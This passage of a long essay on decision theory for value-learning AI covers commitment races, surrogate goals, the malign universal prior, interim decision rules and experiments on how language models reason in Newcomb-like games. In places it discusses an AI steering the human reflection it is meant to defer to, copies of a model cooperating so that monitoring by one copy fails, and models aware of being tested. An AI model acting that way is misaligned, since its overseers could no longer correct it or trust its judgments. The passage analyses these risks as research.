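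One objection is that people seldom end up in such fights. Kokotajlo replies that reputation restrains people, and that few can bind themselves for life on a whim. An AI can bind itself by editing its code, and other agents can read the code to confirm it. Another objection is that no sensible AI would commit so rashly. Kokotajlo answers that each agent can gain by committing early, even though they would do better as a group if they all waited. These replies don't show that races are likely. Two AIs that foresee the danger could leave room in their commitments for reasonable disagreement, although each would then have some reason to exploit the other's leniency.

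*Commitment Races are a technical problem ASI can easily solve*, a post from April 2025, proposed that an agent avoid simulating its rival until it has made its own commitment. Within days, its author reported a potentially fatal flaw, leaving the more modest claim that the proposal might keep a small overlap between the two sides' commitments from turning into a disaster.

A war over water could ruin both towns without changing what either AI believes about human values. Kokotajlo writes that if an AI with good values ended up in fights like this with other value systems, we would wish we had built one that wanted paperclips. A race could also lead an AI to settle on its value hypotheses early to make its commitments more credible, because a rival can't easily predict an AI whose aims may change when it learns more about Ruth.

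### Moving threats to something harmless

A safe Pareto improvement is a change in how agents deal with each other that leaves nobody worse off than they would have been without it, however those dealings would have gone. It doesn't require anyone to settle what a fair bargain is. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tested one kind, in which an agent gets an extra goal to draw threats away from what people care about.

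In the park's case, the park AI could treat the sluice AI burning 10 of its own money as just as bad as a flood. The sluice AI could then threaten to burn the money instead of causing a flood. It would lose nothing by switching, because burning the money costs it the same as a flood and the threat is just as likely to get it paid. But if it carried out the threat, the residents would be unharmed. If all its threats took this form, a park AI that refuses to pay would reduce its average loss from 5 a year to 0, while one that always pays would still lose 28.5.

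The sluice AI has to believe that the park AI cares equally about both. It also has no reason to switch, since the two threats work equally well. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest making the agent slightly less likely to give in to the original threat, but this could change how it deals with someone who hasn't noticed the new goal.

In one experiment, language models faced 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and an equally expensive threat to burn money. The aim was for a model to give in to both equally often. Instructing the model to do this worked much less well than training it on examples or splitting the task into three steps. In the three-step method, the model first detects a threat to burn money, then translates it into the corresponding ordinary threat, and finally responds to the translation in a fresh context. The fresh context matters because a model that remembers the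 original threat may refuse to give in on the grounds that nobody would be hurt.

The three-step method also had the fewest side effects. This is important for a value learner because no person has the extra goal, and if it influenced the AI outside of threats, the AI might spend the park's budget on stopping people from burning banknotes. The method keeps the goal in a translation step, separate from the AI's account of what people value. It is still a partial remedy, because it makes a failed bargain less harmful but does not help the two towns agree on how to divide the water.

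### Capturing the extrapolation

An agent that could change the AI's estimate of what people would want wouldn't need to threaten the AI. This is easiest to see with an exact definition of extrapolated volition. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) offered what he believed was the first precise goal that would not obviously lead to terrible results if an AI pursued it without restrictions, though he did not consider it an adequate solution to controlling AI.

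The definition is built from a model of one person's brain and an imaginary environment in which that person spends centuries reflecting on what is good, as the blog post *Thoughts on the Value-Loading Problem* puts it. The LessWrong discussion *Formalizing value extrapolation* fills in some of the details:

1. Someone records data from a person's brain.
2. A brute-force search, defined mathematically, picks out a model that explains the data.
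3. The modelled person has unlimited computing power and can create companions to help with the thinking.
4. At the end the person outputs a number, and the AI acts so as to make that number as high as possible. The person can make the number depend on what the AI does.

The AI can reason about the probable result of this computation without running it, much as one can estimate the chance that an unknown digit of π is 7. But its values then depend on its beliefs about a calculation nobody has done.

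Some of the difficulties don't involve outsiders. Christiano acknowledged that the modelled person would soon realise they were hypothetical, and might then think differently about how much hypothetical people matter. Small early choices about the environment could also send the reflection in very different directions, and either problem could corrupt the result. Another commenter worried that the AI might consume the universe to get enough computing power, and find the right values only when nobody was left to benefit from them.

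The AI might also influence the answer. If the modelled person thinks about what the AI will do, the AI has a reason to act in whatever way leads that person to choose an easy goal. This resembles pressing Lena to say "roses", except that the AI never speaks to her. One reply was that the hypothetical process should take no input from the AI and not model it. However, the people in that process may find it useful to model the AI when deciding what to ask of it.

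Agents elsewhere might have a similar opportunity. *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out an argument that it credits to Christiano. The Solomonoff prior, also called the universal prior, is a way of assigning probabilities to any sequence of data. It considers every program that could produce the sequence and gives shorter programs more weight, with each extra bit of length halving the weight. The argument goes as follows:

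1. The AI makes predictions with something like the universal prior.
2. Some short programs describe whole universes with simple laws, and intelligent beings evolve in a few of them.
3. Those beings realise that reasoners elsewhere use this prior, and that they can affect its predictions by controlling what their own universe's program outputs.
4. They output data that match everything the AI has observed until an important question arises. Then they output the answer that suits them.
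5. Their program may be shorter than an honest account of the data, which has to specify our universe and the AI's place in it.

If their program were 10 bits shorter than the honest account, it would start with 2^10 = 1,024 times the weight. No earlier observation could reduce that advantage, because both programs predict the same data until the important question.

In Christiano's definition, the modelled person's conclusions could matter most. Suppose the data come from Ruth's brain. The search might pick an imitation that matches her scan perfectly but then, over centuries of deliberation, decides that the universe should be full of whatever the distant beings like.

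An AI that already knew its utility function could defend itself fairly well by acting as if it were outside any simulation, because its choices would probably matter far more there. A value learner is more exposed, because the evidence in doubt is about what its utility function should be. It could still try to ignore every hypothesis in which distant beings produce its data, so that those beings could deceive only the copies they ran themselves. But its designers would have to define exactly which hypotheses to exclude, and nobody knows how to do that.

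Critics also question the premises, since no computer can calculate the universal prior and real AI systems learn in other ways. Defenders answer that any AI in a world too large to model in detail has to reason abstractly about where its observations come from. If it concluded that distant beings had strong reasons to simulate it, it would have to take seriously the possibility that they were doing so. This claim is weaker than the original premise because it depends on the AI finding the argument about those beings convincing.

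Another dispute, in *Am I confused about the malign universal prior argument*, concerns computing power. To steer the prior, the beings must be able to understand its predictions with less computation than using the prior would take. A critic doubted that they could, but one reply was that such gaps in computation are common, because some algorithms solve the same problem far more efficiently than others. That makes steering possible in principle, but the beings would also have to find the right reasoner and moment among a vast number of candidates.

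The argument fails if any of these steps fails, so it is weak evidence that capture will happen. It is a better reason not to define human values as the output of whatever program best fits a brain scan. Continued contact with the real Ruth would give the AI evidence that the scan leaves out, and she could object if the modelled Ruth started to recommend things she found horrible. That check would fail if the modelled Ruth behaved normally until the AI no longer needed the real Ruth's consent.

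## Whether the choice of decision theory can be left to the AI or to the extrapolated people

Designers who can't tell which decision theory is right might leave the question to the AI, which may become cleverer than they are, or to the extrapolated Ruth and Omar, who will have had far longer to think. But the AI has to act before it has an answer, and it can't act without some decision rule.

### Installing a theory or describing one

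In *Superintelligence* (2014), Bostrom lists decision theory among the components that a superintelligent AI's designers must choose, along with its goal, its way of forming beliefs and any requirement that people approve its plans. The designers could install a theory themselves, but they might pick a bad one. Or they could tell the AI to use whichever theory they would have wanted it to use if they had thought long and hard about it. CEV treats values in the same way, by describing how to find them instead of listing them.

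Until the AI knows which theory that is, it needs an interim theory to run the search. Bostrom considers a mixture, in which the AI gives each candidate theory a probability and weights its recommendations by that probability, but says that nobody has worked out how to do this in general. Newcomb's problem shows one difficulty. Taking only box B is worth $979,000 more than taking both boxes under EDT, but $1,000 less under CDT. An AI that gives EDT a probability of only 1% and CDT 99% would take only box B, because 0.01 × $979,000 = $9,790 is more than 0.99 × $1,000 = $990. It would be following a theory it considers almost certainly wrong, because more is at stake if that theory is right. In the same way, giving EDT a small probability could lead an AI to spend most of its resources on cooperating with distant civilisations.

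The designers could limit the influence of the stakes, for instance by giving each theory votes in proportion to its probability. CDT would then win by 99 to 1. Neither way of mixing is obviously right, and an AI that tried to choose between them would need another rule. This regress ends only when the AI uses a rule it hasn't justified, so the designers always have to install some rule directly. They can only hope that many different starting rules would lead to the same decision theory. CDT is a discouraging example, because it leads only to son-of-CDT.

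Bostrom also suggests a deliberately simple interim theory. The AI would ignore exotic considerations, even ones that might turn out to be legitimate, and would switch to a better theory once certain conditions were met. The park AI might order plants and mow the pitch but decline to think about distant galaxies. Bostrom leaves open whether this could work. One requirement is that the AI doesn't use the interim theory to decide whether to give it up. If the interim theory were CDT, for example, the AI would want to add CDT's usual exception to the new theory, for predictors who scanned it before the switch.

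### Judging acts instead of theories

Christiano's proposal in Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* avoids any moment of replacement. He starts with a utility function for worlds, where U(w) is how good he would judge a world *w* to be after an idealised process of reflection. To use it, an AI would have to calculate

E[U(w) | do(a)]

This requires a meaning for "do(a)" and a probability for each world, and decision theorists disagree about the first of these. Christiano therefore defines a second function, for acts:

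U′(a) = how good he would judge the act *a* to be, after an idealised process of reflection

The AI takes the act with the highest E[U′(a)]. The reflecting person works out the right decision theory and uses it to judge the act, so the AI only has to predict that judgment.

Suppose the AI applies this to the order for water plants. Ruth would rate the pond at 7.0 if she concluded on reflection that the order is evidence of what the nursery has in stock, and at 3.0 if she concluded that only the effects of the order count. She would rate the willow grove at 3.6 either way. An AI that gives the first conclusion a probability of *q* expects a rating of 3 + 4*q* for the pond, so it digs one if *q* is above 0.15. As it learns more about how Ruth would reason, *q* changes and its choice may change too, without anyone rewriting its decision theory.

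One objection is that the reflecting person would have to understand the consequences of every act the AI might take. Christiano replies that this person needs to be only as wise as the AI, because consequences the AI can't anticipate won't affect its choice. We would also want a much wiser process than that before letting it decide the entire future.

Christiano still worries about how a very capable AI would work internally. It will have to decide what to think about, since it probably won't list and score every possible act, and it may consist of many parts with their own goals. Aiming at good outcomes might help organise such a system, and it isn't clear that aiming at acts people would approve of could do the same. For example, the part of the park AI that buys gravel can work towards a finished path, but it can't tell from a list of approved purchases what the gravel is for. Christiano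 considers this the best reason to study decision theory today, though a weaker one than people often assume.

The proposal also leaves some of the old disagreement unresolved. Suppose that, as in Lena's case, training has made the AI's choices match what people would want 80% of the time. The AI could calculate E[U′(a)] from its present beliefs, or from the beliefs it would have if it learned that it had chosen *a*. An evidential reasoner does the second, and might again trust its own choice instead of asking. The result also depends on the AI's prior, which it uses to estimate what the reflecting person would say. Mixing verdicts also brings back the problem of stakes if people who accept one theory would give much larger ratings than people who accept another.

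CEV is attractive here mainly because people who would never agree on a decision theory may still agree about acts. The AI can't stay neutral about the lot, as it can about pizza toppings, because leaving the lot empty is also a choice. But causal and evidential reasoners both rate the grove at 3.6 and the empty lot at 0, so both prefer planting willows to doing nothing. If the evidential reasoners are right about the pond, cautiously choosing the grove gives up 3.4.

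### What people may need to understand first

Soares and Fallenstein accept that early AI systems could do some of the research on making later ones safe, if people can trust the results. They want people to concentrate on the problems that can't safely be left to an AI. Computer vision can be left to an AI, since it has its own reasons to improve its sight. But if an AI has a reason to deceive its programmers, they can't rely on it to design a system that won't deceive them.

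They also think it is risky to delegate a crucial task before understanding it. For example, someone who doesn't know probability theory can't ask a machine for better ways to approximate it, only for good ways to adjust their confidence, and will struggle to tell whether the answer is any good.

Soares and Fallenstein want a description of good decisions similar to the one Claude Shannon gave for chess. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play the game, because each step of a calculation follows necessarily from the one before, while no chess move does. In 1950, Shannon described how a machine could in principle play by searching through a tree of possible moves. A full search would take far too long, but his description made clear what practical programs were meant to approximate.

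Christiano could answer that U′ is such a description, since it defines a good act as one that people would approve after reflection. But the designers would then have to define reflection, and if they can't say what separates good reflection from persuasion or drift, they are still delegating a task they don't understand.

Rob Bensinger of MIRI has a different reason for studying decision theory. CDT and EDT both recommend strange behaviour in some cases, and he takes this as a sign of large gaps in our understanding of decisions. This concerns him more than the risk that someone will build in CDT by mistake, and he doesn't mind if an AI comes to reason well without anyone planning it, as long as the system is safe. He expects that filling the gaps would help to explain how optimisation works in general. Sceptics reply that complete mathematical theories of ideal reasoning have done little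 to explain or repair working AI systems, and that the first very capable systems may not resemble the agents in those theories.

Wei Dai, who proposed UDT, doubts that people will soon settle decision theory well enough to rule out flaws that other agents could exploit. Dai therefore wants any AI that might become superintelligent to be able to find and fix flaws in its own decision theory, so it has to be good at philosophy. Dai thinks it would be dangerous to put a superhuman amount of computation into anything else first.

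One critic objected that if designers could be sure an AI would fix all its flaws, they would already have solved decision theory. Dai agreed in a sense, but thought that designing such an AI was an easier way to reach a solution, just as looking for a factoring algorithm is a better way to factor a very large number than trying one divisor after another. Designers also have no definition of a decision-theoretic flaw to check an AI against, and any definition they wrote might be flawed too.

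An AI's way of doing philosophy could be flawed as well, so the regress returns. Dai responds with a guess that, although people's ordinary ways of making decisions don't seem to lead them to a correct decision theory, their ways of arguing may eventually lead them to a correct method in philosophy. This is plausible, but there is some evidence against it. Philosophers have argued about Newcomb's problem since 1969 and still disagree, though they may just need more time.

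Dai distinguishes two ways to build an AI that does philosophy. The designers could understand philosophy well enough to write it as an algorithm, or they could have the AI consult the minds of human philosophers without anyone understanding how those minds do philosophy. CEV is close to the second approach. It lets designers avoid defining philosophy, but the AI inherits any faults in the way people reflect.

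In a 2026 interview with Forethought, a research organisation, Dai discussed whether people need to solve such questions about method before they can trust AIs with the long-run future. He also discussed whether the philosophical and strategic competence of leading AIs will inevitably lag behind their ability in coding, mathematics and science. One clear reason to expect a lag is that developers can reward a model for a valid proof or a program that passes its tests, but they have no agreed answer to Newcomb's problem to check a model's response against.

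Bentham's Bulldog, in *Can AI do philosophy?*, also sees the lack of verifiable answers as the biggest part of the challenge, but thinks it reasonably likely that AIs will do good philosophy anyway. Another 2026 podcast from Forethought discussed whether people could tell that an AI had become superhuman at philosophy, and the danger that developers might select against moral reasoning that looks weird to humans and so lock in something mediocre. The same could happen with decision theory. An AI that recommended paying $10 in counterfactual mugging, after seeing the coin land heads, might be right and still look broken to the people checking it.

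### What the AI must avoid while it waits

The AI may have to use its interim rule for a long time. If rivals have a 0.5% chance each year of exploiting a flaw in the rule, the AI will probably get through ten years unharmed, but its chance of lasting a hundred is only about 61%. During this time, making the best use of the park matters less than keeping later decisions open.

The AI should therefore avoid commitments that nobody can undo, including permanent changes to its own decision rule. Even a commitment to defer to better judgement can go wrong. Suppose the AI binds itself to do whatever a wiser version of itself would have wanted, and defines "wiser" as having better prior probabilities. If it later decides that probabilities are the wrong way to represent uncertainty, it still has to obey the old definition.

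Avoiding commitments has drawbacks too. In a commitment race, a rival may gain by committing while the AI waits. The AI also has to resist threats. It may be best to give it a policy of refusing to give in, which it can't drop by itself but people can lift when the reflection is finished. The sluice AI might then save its threats for the handover, so the new rule would have to deal with them from the start.

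A rival can also exploit an interim rule without threatening anyone. *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (Casper, 2020) describes a game in which an agent may pick one of two boxes. A predictor who can read the agent's source code has put −$1 in the box she expects it to pick and $3 in the other. Let *p* be the probability that a CDT agent gives to the −$1 being in box A. The agent then values box A at 3 − 4*p* dollars and box B at 4*p* − 1. These values add up to 2, so it always values at least one box at $1 or more. It therefore plays and loses $1, and it can lose again each time the predictor offers the game. It would do better to refuse before the predictor fills the boxes, when it can still see that whichever box it later picks will lose.

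Casper hypothesizes that even a superintelligent AI could keep a weakness like this indefinitely, because it rarely or never causes trouble in ordinary situations. If so, routine testing might not reveal a bad interim rule. Casper also thinks that some such weaknesses could help people contain an AI. A restricted interim theory would be a weakness of this kind chosen on purpose, so the designers would need to be sure they could remove it.

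The AI must also not steer the reflection it is waiting for. If it judged its plans by the standard it would have later, it would gain 3.4 by talking people into evidential reasoning, because they would then rate its best option at 7.0 instead of 3.6. The remedy suggested for Lena would work here too. U′ would be defined by what people would conclude if the AI had never tried to influence them. The AI would still have to inform them, because they can't judge an order for water plants without knowing how the nursery makes its forecasts.

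Before the handover, people could ask the AI for a list of cases in which it would act differently under the new rule than under the old one. This is a version of the approval step in Bostrom's list. If the AI chose the cases honestly, people would catch a rule that lets the park flood for no good reason. The list would be less useful where the new rule is right for reasons that people can't follow.

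### Rules that come from training

Designers can also install an interim rule without meaning to. Training gives a language model some tendency in how it reasons about predictors and copies, and a value learner built from that model will start with that tendency.

Theoretical work on this began with simpler systems. In *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (2021), Bell, Linsefors and colleagues studied learners that estimate the average reward for each act and come to favour the act with the highest estimate. They proved that such a learner can settle only on a ratifiable policy, which is one where every act it uses is best given that the agent has that policy.

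For example, suppose a learner currently takes only box B in 70% of rounds, and the predictor forecasts its choice by running a separate copy of the learner's program. The copy makes its own random choice, so box B is full 70% of the time whatever the learner does in that round. Taking one box earns $700,000 on average and taking both earns $701,000. As the learner shifts towards taking both, box B is full less often, but taking both still earns $1,000 more, so the learner keeps shifting until it takes both boxes every time and gets $1,000. The outcome would be different if the forecast matched the learner's actual choice in each round, because taking one box would then earn more. Bell and colleagues also showed that in some problems a learner of this kind can't settle on the best policy, and that in others it normally won't settle on any policy.

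Language models complicate this because their training data also includes what people write about decision theory. In 2024, Oesterheld and other colleagues published *A Dataset of Questions on Decision-Theoretic Reasoning in Newcomb-like Problems*. Some of its questions, such as what CDT recommends in a given case, have uncontroversial answers and measure how well a model understands the theories. Others ask what the model itself would do in cases where the theories disagree. The models that understood the theories better tended to favor EDT more.

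Anthropic's *System Card* (June 2026) for Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 reports the same pattern in the company's recent models. Their understanding and their agreement with EDT both rose when they had more compute for thinking. But the dataset doesn't score agreement with FDT, which gives the same answer as EDT to most of the questions. Anthropic therefore looked at 102 transcripts in which Mythos 5 had worked out what FDT or a related theory would recommend. In 90, the model concluded that FDT and EDT recommended the same answer, and it always gave that answer. In the other 12, it concluded that FDT agreed with CDT and not EDT, and it followed FDT in 10.

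One of those 12 cases was a version of the termite letter with a scandal in place of the termites. Mythos 5 refused to pay, as FDT recommends. But it also recognised the problem, named Yudkowsky and Soares's paper as the source and noted the expected answer. Anthropic acknowledges that the model's awareness of being tested may have affected such results. The results are good evidence that Mythos 5 can apply FDT, but weaker evidence of how it would treat a real blackmailer.

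A small informal test from early 2026, *Every Major LLM is a 1-Box Smoking Thirder*, found that seven leading models all favoured taking one box in Newcomb's problem. ("Thirder" refers to an answer to a separate probability puzzle.) Six of them also chose to smoke in the smoking lesion problem, while the seventh declined to give a personal answer. FDT recommends both choices, while simple versions of CDT and EDT each recommend only one.

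The test then cut the prize in box B from $1,000,000 to $1,001. With a predictor who is right 99% of the time, an EDT or FDT agent now expects about $991 from box B alone and $1,010 from both boxes, so it should take both. DeepSeek and Kimi changed their answers. Grok calculated the same figures as DeepSeek but still took one box, which none of the four decision theories recommends with these payoffs. The post reports single conversations instead of repeated trials, but Grok's answer suggests that a model can learn "take one box" as the answer to a famous question without learning a rule that would support it.

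### Dealing with similar agents

In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested how models act when told how similar they are to another player. Nine models played a one-round prisoner's dilemma at stated similarities from 0% to 100%, in steps of 10%, with ten samples for each decision.

| Model | Behaviour as the stated similarity rises from 0% to 100% |
|---|---|
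| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | From never cooperating to always cooperating, which they reach at a similarity of between 60% and 80% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Cooperates 70% of the time at 80% similarity, then falls back to 0% |
| GPT 5.4 mini | Defects at every level |
| GPT-4o (an older model) | Mixes both moves throughout, cooperating slightly more as similarity rises |

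When the instructions didn't mention similarity, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The models' written reasoning suggests that they cooperated mainly for their own benefit. As the stated similarity rose, arguments that similar players will choose alike became more common, appearing in up to 96% of the reasoning. Concern for the players' total welfare was mostly absent.

A similarity score doesn't determine what a model should do, however. Many models treated a score of *s* as the probability that the other player would make the same move. Most of these assumed that the other player would otherwise defect, as standard game theory recommends. With the payoffs from the earlier dilemma against a copy, where mutual cooperation earns 2 each and mutual defection 1 each, cooperating is then worth 2*s* and defecting is worth 1, so cooperating is better when *s* is above 50%.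 A few assumed that the other player would otherwise make the opposite move, which makes cooperating better only when *s* is above 75%, the same threshold as for an EDT agent facing a near-copy. At a similarity of 60%, the first assumption favors cooperating and the second favors defecting, even for models that reason evidentially in every other respect.

The models were also easy to mislead. Gemini, Grok and Qwen cooperated even when they were told only that a similarity score existed but wasn't available. Gemini and Claude also responded to scores that were random noise. Models that read another model's reasoning to judge how similar it was to them consistently rated the similarity as high. If the park AI behaved like this, the sluice AI could tell it that they were 90% alike, then hoard its own water while the park AI shared.

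A tendency to cooperate with similar agents isn't always good for people either. Anthropic points out that models inclined towards EDT may cooperate with their own copies without communicating, which could make it harder to use one copy to monitor another. Designers might want copies of an AI to cooperate over the park's water, but not to overlook one another's attempts to steer Ruth.

### Whether a trained AI's verdict is worth having

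*Kimi likes causal decision theory more after RL in twin prisoner's dilemmas* shows how easily training can change a model's opinion. After 70 steps of training on 32 versions of the dilemma, Kimi K2.6 was 3.4 times as likely to call CDT the correct decision theory. On the 2024 dataset, which has 130 questions about what a model would do, 24 answers moved from agreeing only with EDT to agreeing only with CDT, and 2 moved the other way. Kimi never answered that it was irrational to cooperate with a copy before training, but did so 18 times out of 20 afterwards.

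The researchers chose a setting where the effect would be easy to produce, and companies are unlikely to train their models on exact copies of this dilemma, so the experiment doesn't show how strong the effect would be in ordinary training. But it weakens the case for asking an AI which decision theory people would accept after long reflection. In those 70 steps, Kimi learned nothing new about people or about the arguments. If its opinion of CDT affects its prediction of what people would conclude after reflection, its answer would depend on which games it had played.

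Agreement among models wouldn't settle the matter. In the same experiment, the researchers asked Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol for their preferred theory, and both chose FDT 100 times out of 100. Human philosophers are far more divided. The models' agreement may reflect an insight that the philosophers missed, or it may come from training on a lot of the same online writing in favour of FDT. Researchers could test this by training models without that writing, giving them the arguments on each side and checking which theory they choose.

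Some researchers think this work can't wait for better AI. Researchers on a project at Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, applied for money on the funding site Manifund to study and influence how models reason about decisions. They consider the work urgent because the decision theory that future AIs end up with may depend on how they arrive at it. They want companies to use the project's methods when training leading models on human feedback.

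The Kimi researchers suggest that companies may be able to override an accidental preference for CDT by training models to reason however the companies want. But a company would then have to choose a decision theory itself, which delegation was supposed to avoid. Anthropic's evaluation measures which theory its models favour but doesn't establish which one they should favour.
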